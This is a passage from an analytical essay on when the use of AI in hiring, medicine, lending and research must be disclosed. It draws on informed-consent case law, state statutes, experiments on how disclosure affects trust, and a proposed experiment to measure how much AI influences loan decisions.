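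Employers also have a reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them, because they then avoid paying for an audit and publishing figures that might end up in a lawsuit, and they don't have to explain anything. Few need to lie to reach that conclusion, since the tests are loose enough for an honest person to settle on the convenient reading. Managers did much the same when they judged their own accounting errors, but the SEC could demand their written analysis.

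New York employers decided for themselves whether their use of AI had to be disclosed, and they left a record only when they decided it did. Nobody else can find out how often they were wrong, which is a serious defect in a disclosure law and one that tougher penalties wouldn't fix. The records don't establish that most employers broke the rules.

Requiring a record each time an employer decides the law doesn't apply would help more. An employer that uses scoring software but considers itself exempt could file a short statement naming the tool and how much weight the employer gives its output. The department could then check 50 random statements against the hiring files. Colorado's presumption of influence gives employers a reason to keep such evidence but doesn't require them to file it. Software vendors could also report how many employers use these tools, a number that every study of Local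 Law 144 has lacked. Wright and colleagues point out that the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or Congress would probably have to require them to report it.

Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has required employers to notify employees when they use AI for the employment purposes the statute covers, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers still have to recognise that their software counts as AI, but they don't have to judge how much it influenced a decision, so employees will get notices about uses that made no difference to them. By June 2026 the state had postponed the rules on what those notices must contain.

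Connecticut will also rely on employers to judge AI's role in hiring. From October 2027, they must give notice when an AI output is a "substantial factor" used to "materially influence" a decision, wording that combines Colorado's old and new tests. Connecticut doesn't require bias audits, so researchers won't have published audits to count.

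## Whether patients must be told that AI was used

A doctor who uses AI has to decide for herself whether to tell patients, but she can look to the law of informed consent for guidance. Under that law, a patient can sue a doctor who left out something material about a treatment, and many courts judge what is material from the patient's point of view.

*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) begins with a patient who has prostate cancer. He can have his doctors monitor the tumour or have his prostate removed, which may leave him impotent or incontinent. His doctor explains the surgery and its risks, and recommends it, but doesn't tell him that she based the recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his records. It isn't obvious whether he has given informed consent.

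### The doctor's standard and the patient's standard

Cohen explains that American states are split roughly evenly over who decides what a doctor must disclose. Some use a physician-based standard. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), the Kansas Supreme Court required only the disclosures that a reasonable doctor would make in similar circumstances.

The others use a patient-based standard, which comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. A young man was paralysed after an operation for back pain. His surgeon put the risk of paralysis at about 1% but hadn't mentioned it to him. The court reasoned that the patient has the right to decide, so his need for information should determine what the doctor tells him. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it when deciding whether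 to have the treatment. Four years later, in *TSC*, the US Supreme Court adopted a very similar test for information given to shareholders.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based standard for disclosing risks in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, because serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and the obstetrician thought most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. Under the court's test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The court added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is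 material.

In both cases the doctor worried that the information would put patients off, which is fairly good evidence that it would have mattered to them.

### Lectures, substitute surgeons and aspirin

The physician-based standard doesn't help much with AI, because doctors have no settled custom of disclosing its use. Cohen found no case law on the question under either standard, so he looked for the closest analogies.

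Many things besides AI shape a doctor's advice, such as a half-remembered lecture, a journal article or the last 30 patients she saw. She has no duty to list these, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If AI is one more input of this kind, she doesn't need to mention it either.

AI could also be more like a substitute doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a New Jersey patient who had asked for a particular surgeon could sue after the surgeon's colleagues operated instead. The analogy is stronger the more automatically a doctor adopts the AI's recommendations. But *Perna* was about surgery, where patients have more reason to expect a particular person, and some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

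Courts have also sometimes required doctors to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), a California doctor hadn't told a patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. A hospital that adopted AI to cut costs, rather than to improve care, would have a somewhat similar conflict.

Cohen also considers whether a doctor should have to disclose AI that she can't explain. The answer depends on whether she has good reason to believe the system works, for example because it did well in trials or the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed it. Any reasonable patient would want to know if she had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, the fortune-telling toy, but doctors recommend aspirin without explaining how it works.

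He concludes that a doctor who doesn't mention AI usually hasn't broken informed consent law. A claim is more plausible if she misled a patient who asked about it, if the AI dominated the decision, if it served some goal other than the patient's health, or if she had no good reason to trust it. The AI's influence therefore matters here because it is evidence of how important the AI was to the patient.

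Even then, the prostate patient would have to prove that an undisclosed risk materialised, for instance that the AI's recommendation was wrong and harmed him. He would also have to prove that he, or a prudent person in his position, would have chosen differently if told about the AI. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still describe the law as uncertain and propose an approach based on doctors and patients making decisions together.

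### The argument from patients' aversion

Findley, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, reached the opposite conclusion by considering how patients react. According to Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, they argue that information is probably material if disclosing it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decision about consent. They expected AI to have this effect because hype and scare stories have given many patients strong views about it. People also tend to avoid algorithms even when they outperform humans, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

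For *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) first interviewed 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona, and asked them to imagine that they might have leukaemia. Most said they would choose an oncologist over an AI lab, even though the interviewers told them that the lab was more accurate. Most also said they would generally want to know if their doctors used AI.

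The researchers then gave 2,675 Americans a story in which their family doctor offered them a choice between a specialist and a clinic where AI did all the analysis. Insurance would pay for only one. They randomly varied eight details, such as the disease and whether the doctor said that the AI was more accurate. When the responses were weighted to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% chose the AI. Hearing that the AI was more accurate raised the odds of choosing it by 48%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Whether the disease was leukaemia or sleep apnoea made no significant difference, although Cohen had guessed that patients would care more about AI when the decision was important.

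If a family doctor sent 100 of these people to the AI clinic without telling them what it was, about 53 would have preferred the specialist. Although this almost even split shows little aversion to AI, it is strong evidence that patients should know when a machine replaces a doctor.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about the prostate patient, whose doctor used AI and then advised him herself. It never offered a choice between a specialist who used AI and one who didn't. Everyone also knew about the AI from the start, so the results don't show how many patients would change their minds on learning about it.

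Findley and colleagues' proposed test is also stricter than the one in Canterbury. A reasonable patient could attach significance to a fact and still make the same decision. A patient has to prove separately, as part of causation, that the fact would have changed the decision.

### Hatherley's objections

Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues that doctors have no ethical duty to disclose AI that only supports their decisions. He makes four objections to the argument from materiality.

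Hatherley borrows a comparison from Cohen and asks why a doctor should have to disclose using AI but not lectures or journals. The comparison works well when a doctor weighs the software's advice against other evidence, but badly when she adopts whatever it recommends, since no journal article picks a treatment for a particular patient. Hatherley would say that such a doctor is misusing the software and should stop, rather than disclose it and carry on. He is right that she should stop, but until she does, a patient who knew about the AI could get a second opinion before his surgery.

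He also objects that researchers had found aversion to algorithms, but not to people who use them. This was already doubtful, because Robertson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients trusted doctors less for relying on non-human decision aids. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) then tested the claim directly in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, by showing 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors. The advertisements differed only in whether they said the doctor used AI, and for what. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement didn't mention AI and 3.16 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. People also rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic.

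These effects are fairly small, and choosing a doctor from an advertisement is very different from refusing an operation. Still, people do seem averse to doctors who use AI. The study also raises a problem for Findley and colleagues' argument, because willingness fell to 3.32 even when the doctor used AI only for administration, and the differences between the three uses weren't statistically significant. If a drop of that size makes AI use material, doctors might have to disclose even that they use AI to schedule appointments.

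Hatherley also objects that algorithm aversion is an irrational bias, so a reasonable patient wouldn't have it. That may be fair to someone who wants only the right diagnosis but still chooses an oncologist over a more accurate AI. But some patients have better reasons. Cohen imagines a system for breast cancer care that gives African-American women worse recommendations because their breast density tends to differ and its developers trained it on too few of them. It is rational for a Black woman to want to know whether her doctor used such a system. *Race in the Machine* argues that racial justice might require reforming informed consent so that people of colour learn when a technology that probably encodes unequal care is managing their health.

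Hatherley argues that doctors also have biases and aren't expected to disclose them. But a doctor may not know her own biases, while a developer can test a model on different groups of patients and publish the results.

### When a prejudice creates a duty

Hatherley's remaining objection is harder to answer. Suppose many patients in a homophobic society would change their consent decisions if they learned that their doctor was gay. Under the test that Findley and colleagues propose, the doctor would have to tell them. The reasoning is circular, because patients' reactions make the fact material and so justify disclosing it, whether or not patients have good reason to react that way.

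The obvious solution is to rely on the word "reasonable". Cohen argues that this word makes the standard partly moral, so data on what patients care about can't by themselves establish what the law should count. But somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable. If doctors decide, the patient's standard turns back into the doctor's, which the court in Canterbury was trying to avoid.

A narrower solution is to count a preference only if it concerns the treatment or how the doctor chose it. This would exclude preferences about a doctor's sexuality but include those about an AI system's accuracy for similar patients, or about a hospital policy that discourages doctors from overruling it. This is close to Cohen's own proposal. He thinks the moral case for disclosure is strongest when a hospital or insurer restricts the doctor's freedom to disregard the AI, or when she lacks good reason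 to believe it is right.

The rule can also change the preferences it is supposed to follow. Cohen points out that patients' concern about AI depends partly on how common they think it is, which depends partly on whether doctors have to disclose it. Singling AI out for disclosure may also suggest that it is dangerous. He compares this to special consent requirements for abortion, which are often meant to discourage women from having one.

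### What patients say and what they do

In a national US survey that Platt (2026) presented, 95.2% of patients wanted health-care providers to notify them about AI, and 62.7% called this very important. Patients wanted to know about privacy, bias, safety and how well the AI works.

Patients can want to be told about AI and still support its use. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) found that 62.0% of 12,652 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The figure was 79.7% among those who called themselves AI experts and 46.2% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026), 64% thought health care should use AI and 12% disagreed. But 50% thought you couldn't trust a computer to make medical decisions, while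 23% thought you could.

Very few patients refuse AI note-taking when given the choice. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025) cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused software that listens to appointments and drafts the record. The clinics told patients about the software with signs or in person. Some patients probably never read the sign, and others may not have wanted to argue with their doctor. Note-taking also usually affects treatment less than a recommendation to operate does. Even so, the gap between 95% and 0.5% suggests that many people want to know about AI without intending to act on the information. The note-taking software would be immaterial under the test that Findley and colleagues propose, but one could argue either way under the wording of Canterbury.

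Patients also disagree about how often doctors should ask for consent to use AI. In the focus groups reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), some participants saw no need for separate consent, others were happy to consent once, and others wanted a say every time AI analysed their data.

### How a patient differs from an investor

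The prostate patient makes one decision about his own body, and he can't reverse the surgery if he regrets it. A court can't use a market price to measure what other patients would have thought of his doctor not mentioning the AI, so it has to rely on expert witnesses, surveys about hypothetical situations, or its own idea of what patients want.

A patient may also object to AI for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In the radiology survey, 93% said it was important to be treated as a person. Evidence that the system is accurate won't change the mind of someone who refuses AI on that ground. Judges disagree about whether a reasonable investor can care about anything but returns, but patients can clearly refuse treatment for non-medical reasons. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, can refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life.

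However, a patient's right to refuse for any reason doesn't mean they must be told every fact that might give them a reason. For example, a surgeon needn't volunteer that her gloves came from a country the patient boycotts.

A doctor, unlike a company, can ask her patient what he wants to know. Cohen considers a rule under which doctors would offer to explain how they reached a recommendation, and describe the AI's role only to patients who accept. He doubts that people can tell whether they want information before they have heard it. But the offer would help a patient who already knows he distrusts AI. In Britain, telling the doctor about that distrust would also support his claim to be told about AI use, under the part of the Montgomery test that concerns the particular patient.

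### Where California and Texas draw the line

Some legislatures have written separate rules for health-care AI. California's AB 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025, according to National Law Review. It applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. They must add a disclaimer saying that AI generated the message, and tell the patient how to reach a human. An amendment limited the law to clinical information, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) explains, so it doesn't cover a message that only confirms an appointment.

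The law exempts messages from the disclaimer if a human provider reviews them before they go out, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*. This is another test of human involvement, so a doctor who barely glances at the messages may still avoid the disclaimer. The law also doesn't cover the prostate patient, because his doctor gave him the AI's recommendation in her own words.

In Texas, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell their patients under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. Diagnosis here includes recommending a treatment based on a patient's records. Practitioners must also review the records that the AI creates, but doing so doesn't excuse them from disclosing. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible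 in an emergency.

The prostate patient would then know that his doctor had used AI, but not necessarily whether it had confirmed her opinion or replaced it. The notice also wouldn't make a badly tested system safer. Hatherley warns that hospitals could use disclosure to avoid accountability by saying the patient knew about the AI and agreed. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) similarly argues that a patient's consent can't excuse the shortcomings of an AI tool. Although the prostate patient can decide whether he wants surgery, he can't be expected to check how well the software predicts cancer.

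## What people want disclosed and how they react

One way to find out what patients, job applicants or borrowers want to know about AI is to ask them. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer science researchers when the use of AI for a research paper needs to be disclosed. The respondents rated 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary).

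The average rating was 2.95, close to the middle of the scale, but the tasks differed a good deal:

| Task done with AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 |
| Proposing new hypotheses | 3.54 |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 |
| Cleaning and reformatting data | 3.24 |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 |
| Finding relevant literature | 2.46 |

Editing a paper to make it more readable also scored below 2.5. In general, respondents thought disclosure most necessary for designing research and least necessary for writing it up.

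Respondents rated each task at three levels of human involvement. Compared with when the question didn't mention the author's role, ratings were on average 0.49 points higher when AI did most of the work and the author checked it only loosely, and 0.44 points lower when the author did most of the work and supervised the AI closely. The difference between these two ratings is nearly as large as the difference between the ratings for proposing a hypothesis and finding literature.

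Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that conferences require disclosure for tasks that score at least 3.5 and only recommend it for those that score between 2.5 and 3.5. A list of tasks is easy to apply, but it leaves out how closely the author supervised the AI, which respondents cared about almost as much as the task. On these averages, a translation that the author barely checked would score about 3.8 and a hypothesis that the author closely supervised would score about 3.1, so the two would swap categories.

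The survey covers one profession, and people with strong views on disclosure were probably more likely to answer it. Respondents also disagreed widely, so a rating near 3 can come from a group split between "always" and "never".

### How much trust disclosure costs

People often trust someone less after learning that they used AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Adding that the AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output didn't help, and making disclosure mandatory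 didn't prevent the loss of trust either.

The pair tested an explanation in a later study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 among those told about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. Those told about ChatGPT also found his way of working less typical and saw him as less committed to his job and less authentic.

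News readers react similarly. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that in two experiments with more than 4,000 participants, the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in both true and false stories by 7 to 14 percentage points and did not make readers better at spotting false news.

Readers may also react worse to a detailed disclosure than to a brief one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short political and lifestyle articles from fictional news outlets. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line notice about AI, and the other read articles with a paragraph that described what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers said they would subscribe to the outlet in 50% of sessions without a notice, 44% with the one-line notice and 28% with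 the detailed one. Detailed notices also lowered trust in lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15, but made no difference to trust in political ones.

The analysis covered only 34 people, and the overall drop in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance. The detailed notices also disclosed more uses of AI. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional uses rather than to the length of the notice.

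### What happened on Kickstarter

*How to Disclose?* measured how backers reacted after the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators, in August 2023, to state whether and how they had used AI. The researchers compared 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after the change. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one term from a long list. After the change, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and had 23.9% fewer backers than they would have if they had kept pace with other projects.

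That would be a large penalty for disclosing AI use, but the estimate is indirect. About 15% of projects matched an AI term, while only 6% of those that ended after the change carried a disclosure, so the 39.8% is an average that probably includes many projects that disclosed nothing. Backers could also see the AI terms in a project's description before the policy existed. And the AI-related projects of 2024 may have been worse than those of 2022, because better tools let more people launch a project with little effort. The two groups did follow similar trends in the year before the change, so the gap wasn't already widening.

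The same study included four small online experiments on what backers dislike. People's willingness to pledge averaged 1.9 on a seven-point scale when AI had done most of the creative work and 4.6 when its role was limited. They thought a creator who relied heavily on AI was less competent. They were more willing to pledge after a specific explanation of how the creator had used AI (4.8) than after a vague one (3.2), and excessive praise for the technology put them off.

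Backers may pledge less for reasons other than prejudice. Someone who wants to pay an illustrator for hand-drawn work has a good reason to lose interest when a program drew the pictures.

### When disclosure does no harm

Disclosure sometimes has little effect on how people react, or even improves their reactions. In the news experiment, trust was about the same with a one-line notice as with none. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which disclosure made research summaries seem more trustworthy, because readers who saw no statement speculated about whether AI had written them. *How to Disclose?* cites research on short videos in which disclosure made viewers more willing to engage, particularly when the AI seemed capable.

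People's reactions also depend on when they learn that AI was involved. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing at the start that AI had produced a message made it less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but they still trusted the institution behind it. When they learned about the AI only afterwards, their trust in the source fell substantially. A health agency that expects to need the public's trust again might reasonably accept lower credibility and retention for one message to avoid losing that trust.

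The largest experiment on AI in hiring also found little resistance. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly gave 70,000 job applicants a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews*. Applicants accepted offers at similar rates and rated the interviews similarly, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five of those given a choice picked the AI, possibly because it was more convenient. But human recruiters still decided whom to hire in all three groups.

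### What applicants care about

That last condition may explain much of the result. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what an applicant could do about it.

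| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides, with AI's help | 27.2 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Job seekers valued a human decision about as much as avoiding 20 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. They cared much less about whether the AI made suggestions to the human or screened applicants first, a difference of only 3 points. This supports laws that depend on whether a person made the decision, at least in hiring. But the systems all used AI, so the experiment can't show how much applicants would value avoiding it altogether.

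They also valued a right to human review about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many. This suggests they wanted review for more than correcting errors, since otherwise they would have valued it more when errors were more common. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites two studies in which human review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the organisation.

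The evidence on lending is thinner. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. If that is right, rejected borrowers may care less about the AI itself than about how quickly they can get the decision reconsidered.

A notice can also change how applicants behave, even if they don't object to it. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people presented themselves as more analytical when they expected AI to assess them, because they assumed it values logic over intuition. In one study, participants imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they would approach a task. They averaged 6.00 out of 7 when expecting an AI assessor and 5.59 when expecting a human one, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.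 The effect was weaker but still present when a human would make the final decision.

This could change who gets the job. In another of the studies, Goergen and colleagues calculated that with a pass mark of 6, 27% of participants would pass under AI assessment but fail under human assessment. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked people to consider that the software might give weight to other things. A bare notice that an employer uses AI may therefore lead applicants to adapt to what they imagine the system rewards. A sentence about what the software measures might prevent that.

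### Why silence pays

People who use AI lose more trust by admitting it than by staying silent if they are unlikely to be found out. Ober reports that trust falls even further when someone else exposes the AI use than when the user admits it. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of her clients' trust by admitting it and 40% by being exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10%, she loses 4% on average by staying silent. Silence remains the better choice until the chance of exposure passes 50%. For admission to be better at a 10% chance, she would have to lose 200% of her clients' trust when exposed, which is impossible, so a disclosure law would need either fines or much better detection.

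Clients could remove this advantage by assuming that any designer who says nothing has used AI, but people often don't assume this. In Long's experiment, professional-quality messages didn't lead audience members to suspect AI if they hadn't been told about it. Readers of research summaries in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment were more suspicious, so saying nothing may become less of an advantage as AI becomes more common.

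People have the strongest incentive to hide their use of AI when others care most about it. If half of the designer's clients would leave if they learned that AI drew their logos, that is good evidence that they care, and it also gives her a reason to keep quiet. If disclosure is voluntary, people will therefore mostly disclose uses that nobody minds. A vague duty isn't much better, because she can persuade herself that her use was too minor to count, as some New York employers may have done.

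SciELO's *The transparency paradox when using generative AI in academic research* (2025) notes that few researchers declare their AI use, even though they broadly agree that they should. Computer scientists disclose more often where conferences ask for a statement. Mohapatra and Pruthi found statements in 64% of papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference and 40% of those accepted at the EMNLP 2025 conference. But 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing the text, which the survey respondents thought rarely needed disclosure, and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data, which they thought most needed it.

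Authors presumably use AI to polish sentences far more often than to generate data, so these figures don't prove that anyone hid anything. They are also what one would expect if authors disclosed only the harmless uses. Almost half of the ICLR statements also listed what the authors had *not* used AI for, the detail that survey respondents considered least necessary.

### Notices that nobody reads

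A strict disclosure duty with heavy penalties can fail by producing so many notices that people ignore them. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that fails to warn can face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. An unnecessary warning costs only the price of a sign, so many businesses post one to be safe. Californians see similar warnings in parking garages, hotels and restaurants. Even a driver who reads the sign can't use it to choose a garage if every garage in town has the same one.

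Employers have the same incentive with AI notices when they can post one sentence for everybody and risk a penalty only for leaving it out. That sentence can also stop describing what the employer does. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It contained nearly everything the survey respondents had asked for, including an acceptance of responsibility, but the 95 groups of authors probably had not all used AI in exactly the same way.

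There are early signs that readers will skip AI notices too. Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people and told them to read the disclosure before each article. Six didn't notice or read it in at least one session, and the researchers excluded them. That is a high rate of inattention for a laboratory, where people are paid to read and have nothing else to do. Of the remaining 34, six said people would probably skip the detailed notices, and some compared them to cookie notices, which people accept without reading.

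Fifteen participants suggested a short notice with a link to the details. This would suit a reader who cares about AI in political news but not in fashion news, though only if the notice is specific enough for her to decide whether to click.

Later experiments will be harder to interpret as people get used to AI. Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust may fade as AI becomes more common, but they aren't sure. If it does, people may have stopped minding the use of AI, or they may have stopped reading the notices. Those two cases would have very different results under a test of importance, and researchers can't tell them apart from a trust score alone.

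### Wanting to know and deciding differently

Survey respondents can say that disclosure is necessary without giving anything up. Nearly all patients in one survey wanted to know about AI, yet very few refused AI note-taking when clinics offered them the choice. If wanting to know a fact were enough to make it material, almost any use of AI would qualify, and people would receive the flood of trivial information that worried Justice Marshall.

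A change in what people decide is stronger evidence than a survey rating, particularly when they have something to lose. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,000 applicants for real technology jobs in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. Asking applicants to record answers with no interviewer present reduced the share who continued by 53%, while asking them to do a live online interview reduced it by 20%. Applicants were reacting to the recorded format, which an employer can use without any AI, but some gave up a chance at a job over it.

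Still, requiring that a notice change people's decisions would be too strict, and the test in TSC doesn't require it. A job applicant with no other prospects will apply whatever the notice says, and a refused borrower has no decision left to change. The experiments on trust don't measure whether a notice matters to that borrower. To find out, researchers would have to send it to some refused applicants and not others, then count how many in each group found errors or asked for a review.

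Disclosure can also change a decision for the worse, as when an "AI-generated" label led readers to distrust true stories. In other cases, the notice exists so that people can change their decision. Among the 34 news readers, 22 preferred the detailed disclosures, even though those discouraged people from subscribing. Prajod and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and trust. It is a trade-off for the outlet, but readers who decide not to pay after learning how the outlet uses AI are making use of the disclosure.

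Reactions also depend on who is asked. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) asked Americans whether they would rather have a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI decide on welfare benefits. On a 100-point scale, people who claimed benefits were 5.9 points less willing to accept the AI than people who didn't. The gap is small, but a survey of the general public would mostly miss it, because only about a fifth of the sample were claimants.

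Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points, and by 4.2 points in a British version of the study that paid them for accurate guesses. Their guesses weren't noticeably better if they knew a claimant or had claimed other benefits in the past. In the British study, claimants guessed non-claimants' views almost exactly. A judge or bank manager imagining what a refused applicant would want to know is usually in the same position as the non-claimants.

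## Trying a five percent rule on AI influence

An AI version of the accountants' five percent rule might excuse a bank from disclosing software that made less than a 5% difference to its loan decisions, but the rule would have to define what the 5% measures. The best candidate is counterfactual influence, the share of decisions that would have been different without the AI output. If a bank decides 1,000 loans and 30 would have gone the other way without the AI, the AI's influence is 3%.

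Nobody can observe this for a single loan, because the bank decides each loan only once. But the bank can estimate the figure for a large group of loans with a fairly simple experiment.

### Hiding the recommendation

The bank has the AI produce a recommendation for every application and stores each one. It assigns the applications to loan officers at random and hides the recommendations from a random half of the officers. After a few months, it compares each decision with the stored recommendation. Officers who never saw the recommendations will often match them anyway, because they read the same payslips. If the officers who saw the recommendations matched them more often, the AI probably caused the difference.

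Suppose the bank collects 1,000 decisions of each kind:

| | AI hidden | AI shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval, officer approves | 500 | 535 |
| AI recommends approval, officer refuses | 80 | 45 |
| AI recommends refusal, officer refuses | 320 | 365 |
| AI recommends refusal, officer approves | 100 | 55 |
| Total agreement with the AI | 820 | 900 |
| Total approvals | 600 | 590 |

Agreement rises by 80, so the AI changed at least 8% of decisions. Total approvals fall by only ten because the AI produced 35 extra approvals and 45 extra refusals.

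A 5% line gives opposite answers depending on which figure the bank uses:

| Measure | Result | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of agreement with the AI | 90% | Yes |
| Decisions changed | At least 8% | Yes |
| Change in the approval rate | 1 percentage point | No |

A bank that wants to avoid sending notices will prefer the approval rate. But the loans that 35 applicants gained do not help the 45 others who lost one. The SEC's staff refused to let companies offset accounting errors in this way.

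The 8% is a minimum because some officers may react against the software. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls a decision "yielding" if the person matches the recommendation only when she sees it, and "contrarian" if she matches it only when she doesn't see it. The rise in agreement equals the yielding decisions minus the contrarian ones. If 100 decisions were yielding and 20 were contrarian, agreement would rise by 80, although the AI had changed 120 decisions. The bank's figures allow for as many as 280 changes, but only if every disagreement in both groups depended on whether the officer could see the recommendation. That is unlikely, so the true share is probably much closer to 8% than to 28%.

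The 8% rise in agreement is also subject to chance. With 1,000 decisions in each group, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 11%.

The result also depends on when the bank runs the test. Officers may distrust new software in the first week and accept its recommendations with little scrutiny by the sixth month, or start ignoring it after too many false alarms. If officers see recommendations on only some files, habits they learn on those files can carry over to the rest. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of people deciding with an algorithm's help and found that only 51 checked for such changes. They recommend giving some people the software throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it at staggered times for the rest.

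Another way is to have each officer record a decision, then show her the recommendation and let her change her mind. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment, used this order because it shows the AI's effect even when the first choice and the recommendation agree. This order would also reveal contrarian decisions directly. But an officer may be reluctant to change an answer she has just recorded, and the bank has to pay for a full review before she sees the output. Colorado's draft rules accepted a judgment recorded this way as evidence against influence, so a few employers may collect the data anyway.

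### Agreement and stated weight

The two measures easiest to collect are also the worst. Agreement has the weakness that Crenshaw found in Colorado's presumption, because officers often reach the same decision as the software for their own reasons. If the bank hid the recommendations from everyone, its rate of agreement would still suggest 82% influence. *From Text to Trust* (2025) allowed for this in an experiment on AI advice by calculating how often people who never saw the advice would have appeared to follow it.

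Stated weight is how much the employer or bank says the AI's output counts, as in New York City's weighting test. A score with a 20% weight changes almost nothing if every applicant scores between 70 and 72 out of 100, but it can change a great deal if scores range from 0 to 100. If officers add up scores by formula, the bank can recalculate the totals without the AI and count the changes without running an experiment, though it would have to decide how to redistribute the missing 20%. If officers use their judgment, the stated weight is only their opinion of their own reasoning, and the evidence from hiring suggests that this opinion can be badly wrong.

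### Bail decisions in Wisconsin and Utah

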